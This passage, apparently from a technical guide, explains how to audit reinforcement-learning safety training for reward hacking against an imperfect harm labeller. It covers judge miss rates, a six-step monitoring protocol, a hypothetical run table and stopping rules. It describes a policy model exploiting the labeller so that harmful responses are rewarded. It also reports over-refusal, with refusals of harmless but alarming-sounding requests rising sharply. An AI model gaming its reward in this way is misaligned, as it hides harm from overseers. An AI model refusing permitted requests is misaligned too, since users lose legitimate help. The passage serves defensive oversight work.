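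Lee and colleagues sent only Jev's uncertain verdicts to GPT-4o-mini for a second judgement. In a human-checked sample, it caught seven of nine harmful responses among the uncertain ones but also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. Refusals of safe prompts that sound alarming rose from 26% to 50% in one Llama run and from 16% to 39% in the other. Jev's confident misses were not sent to GPT-4o-mini, and sending them would have helped little. Of the ten that people had labelled harmful, GPT-4o-mini caught none, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught one each. This is another reason to have people label some of the responses that the reward model scores with high confidence.

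*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a second model to recheck maths answers that a simple checker has rejected, and so estimates how many correct answers the checker rejects. For harm labels, rechecking only the rejected responses would reveal harmless responses that were wrongly rejected, but not harmful ones that were accepted.

How often to substitute human labels depends on how harmful the errors are. Egashira and colleagues periodically replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one. Doing so every ten steps prevented most of the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required it every second step. In a run like those by Lee and colleagues, with 300 steps of 256 responses each, the first schedule would need 7,680 human labels and the second 38,400. Few teams can afford the second, and stopping early to repair the reward is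 cheaper.

### Monitoring a training run

A team can set up the checks as follows.

1. **Fix the tests before training.** Choose harmful prompts from every important category and a separate set of harmless requests, including some that sound alarming. Freeze the versions of all the judges, and record the starting policy's results.
2. **Generate new responses at each checkpoint.** Use the same prompts every time, and keep them out of the training data.
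3. **Have people label a random sample.** They should not see the reward or know which checkpoint a response came from. Include enough responses with high rewards to find misses.
4. **Score everything with an independent labeller.** It must not supply the reward, and ideally it comes from another developer. Send its disagreements with the reward to people as well, but keep these out of the random sample when estimating rates.
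5. **Calculate four numbers.** These are the average reward, the share of responses that are harmful, the share that are harmful but rewarded, and the refusal rate on harmless requests.
6. **Apply stopping rules written in advance.** Otherwise a rising reward makes it tempting to explain away a bad result.

In a hypothetical run, a "safe" label earns a reward of 1. People label one response to each of 400 harmful prompts, and refusals are measured on a separate set of 200 harmless requests.

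| Step | Average reward | Harmful | Harmful but rewarded | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 120 (30%) | 12 (3.0%) | 12 (6%) |
| 100 | 0.86 | 48 (12%) | 10 (2.5%) | 16 (8%) |
| 200 | 0.95 | 32 (8%) | 20 (5.0%) | 24 (12%) |
| 300 | 0.98 | 40 (10%) | 36 (9.0%) | 44 (22%) |

At step 100 the policy is improving. The labeller now misses 21% of the harmful responses, up from 10%, but it misses slightly fewer in total. By step 200, rewarded harm has risen by 2 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from −0.7 to 4.7, so the team needs more labels to tell whether the rise is real. At step 300 the increase is 6 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 9.3, and the policy is exploiting the labeller. The team would not have noticed this from the reward, which is at its highest, or from total harm, which has fallen by two-thirds.

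Yao and colleagues also suggest counting failures among the new responses to only those prompts on which the reward has risen since the start. For example, if the reward has risen on 116 of the 400 prompts by step 300 and 24 of the new responses to those prompts are harmful, the failure rate is 21%. This is about twice the rate for all prompts, so the gains in reward fall disproportionately on harmful responses.

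The stopping rules could be these:

- Stop if the whole interval for the change in rewarded harm is above zero.
- Collect more human labels if the interval includes zero, or if the independent labeller and the reward increasingly disagree.
- Stop if refusals of harmless requests have risen by more than ten percentage points.

The first rule, and the use of human labels when the interval includes zero, follow the protocol of Lee and colleagues. They derived most of its criteria from their own results, so nobody has yet tested it on a new set of runs. If a team samples several responses per prompt, it should calculate the intervals by resampling whole prompts, because responses to the same prompt tend to be alike. The team also has to allow for repeated testing. Ten harm categories and three checkpoints require 30 tests. If each test has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent,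 at least one false alarm will occur in 53% of runs in which nothing is wrong. Unless the harm is severe, it is therefore better to treat an alarm in a single category as a reason to label more responses in that category.

When a rule stops the run, the team can return to the last checkpoint that passed, find out what the rewarded failures have in common, and have people label more examples of that kind. The team should then retrain the reward model and repeat the audit before continuing. Restarting with the same reward would probably lead the policy back to the same error.
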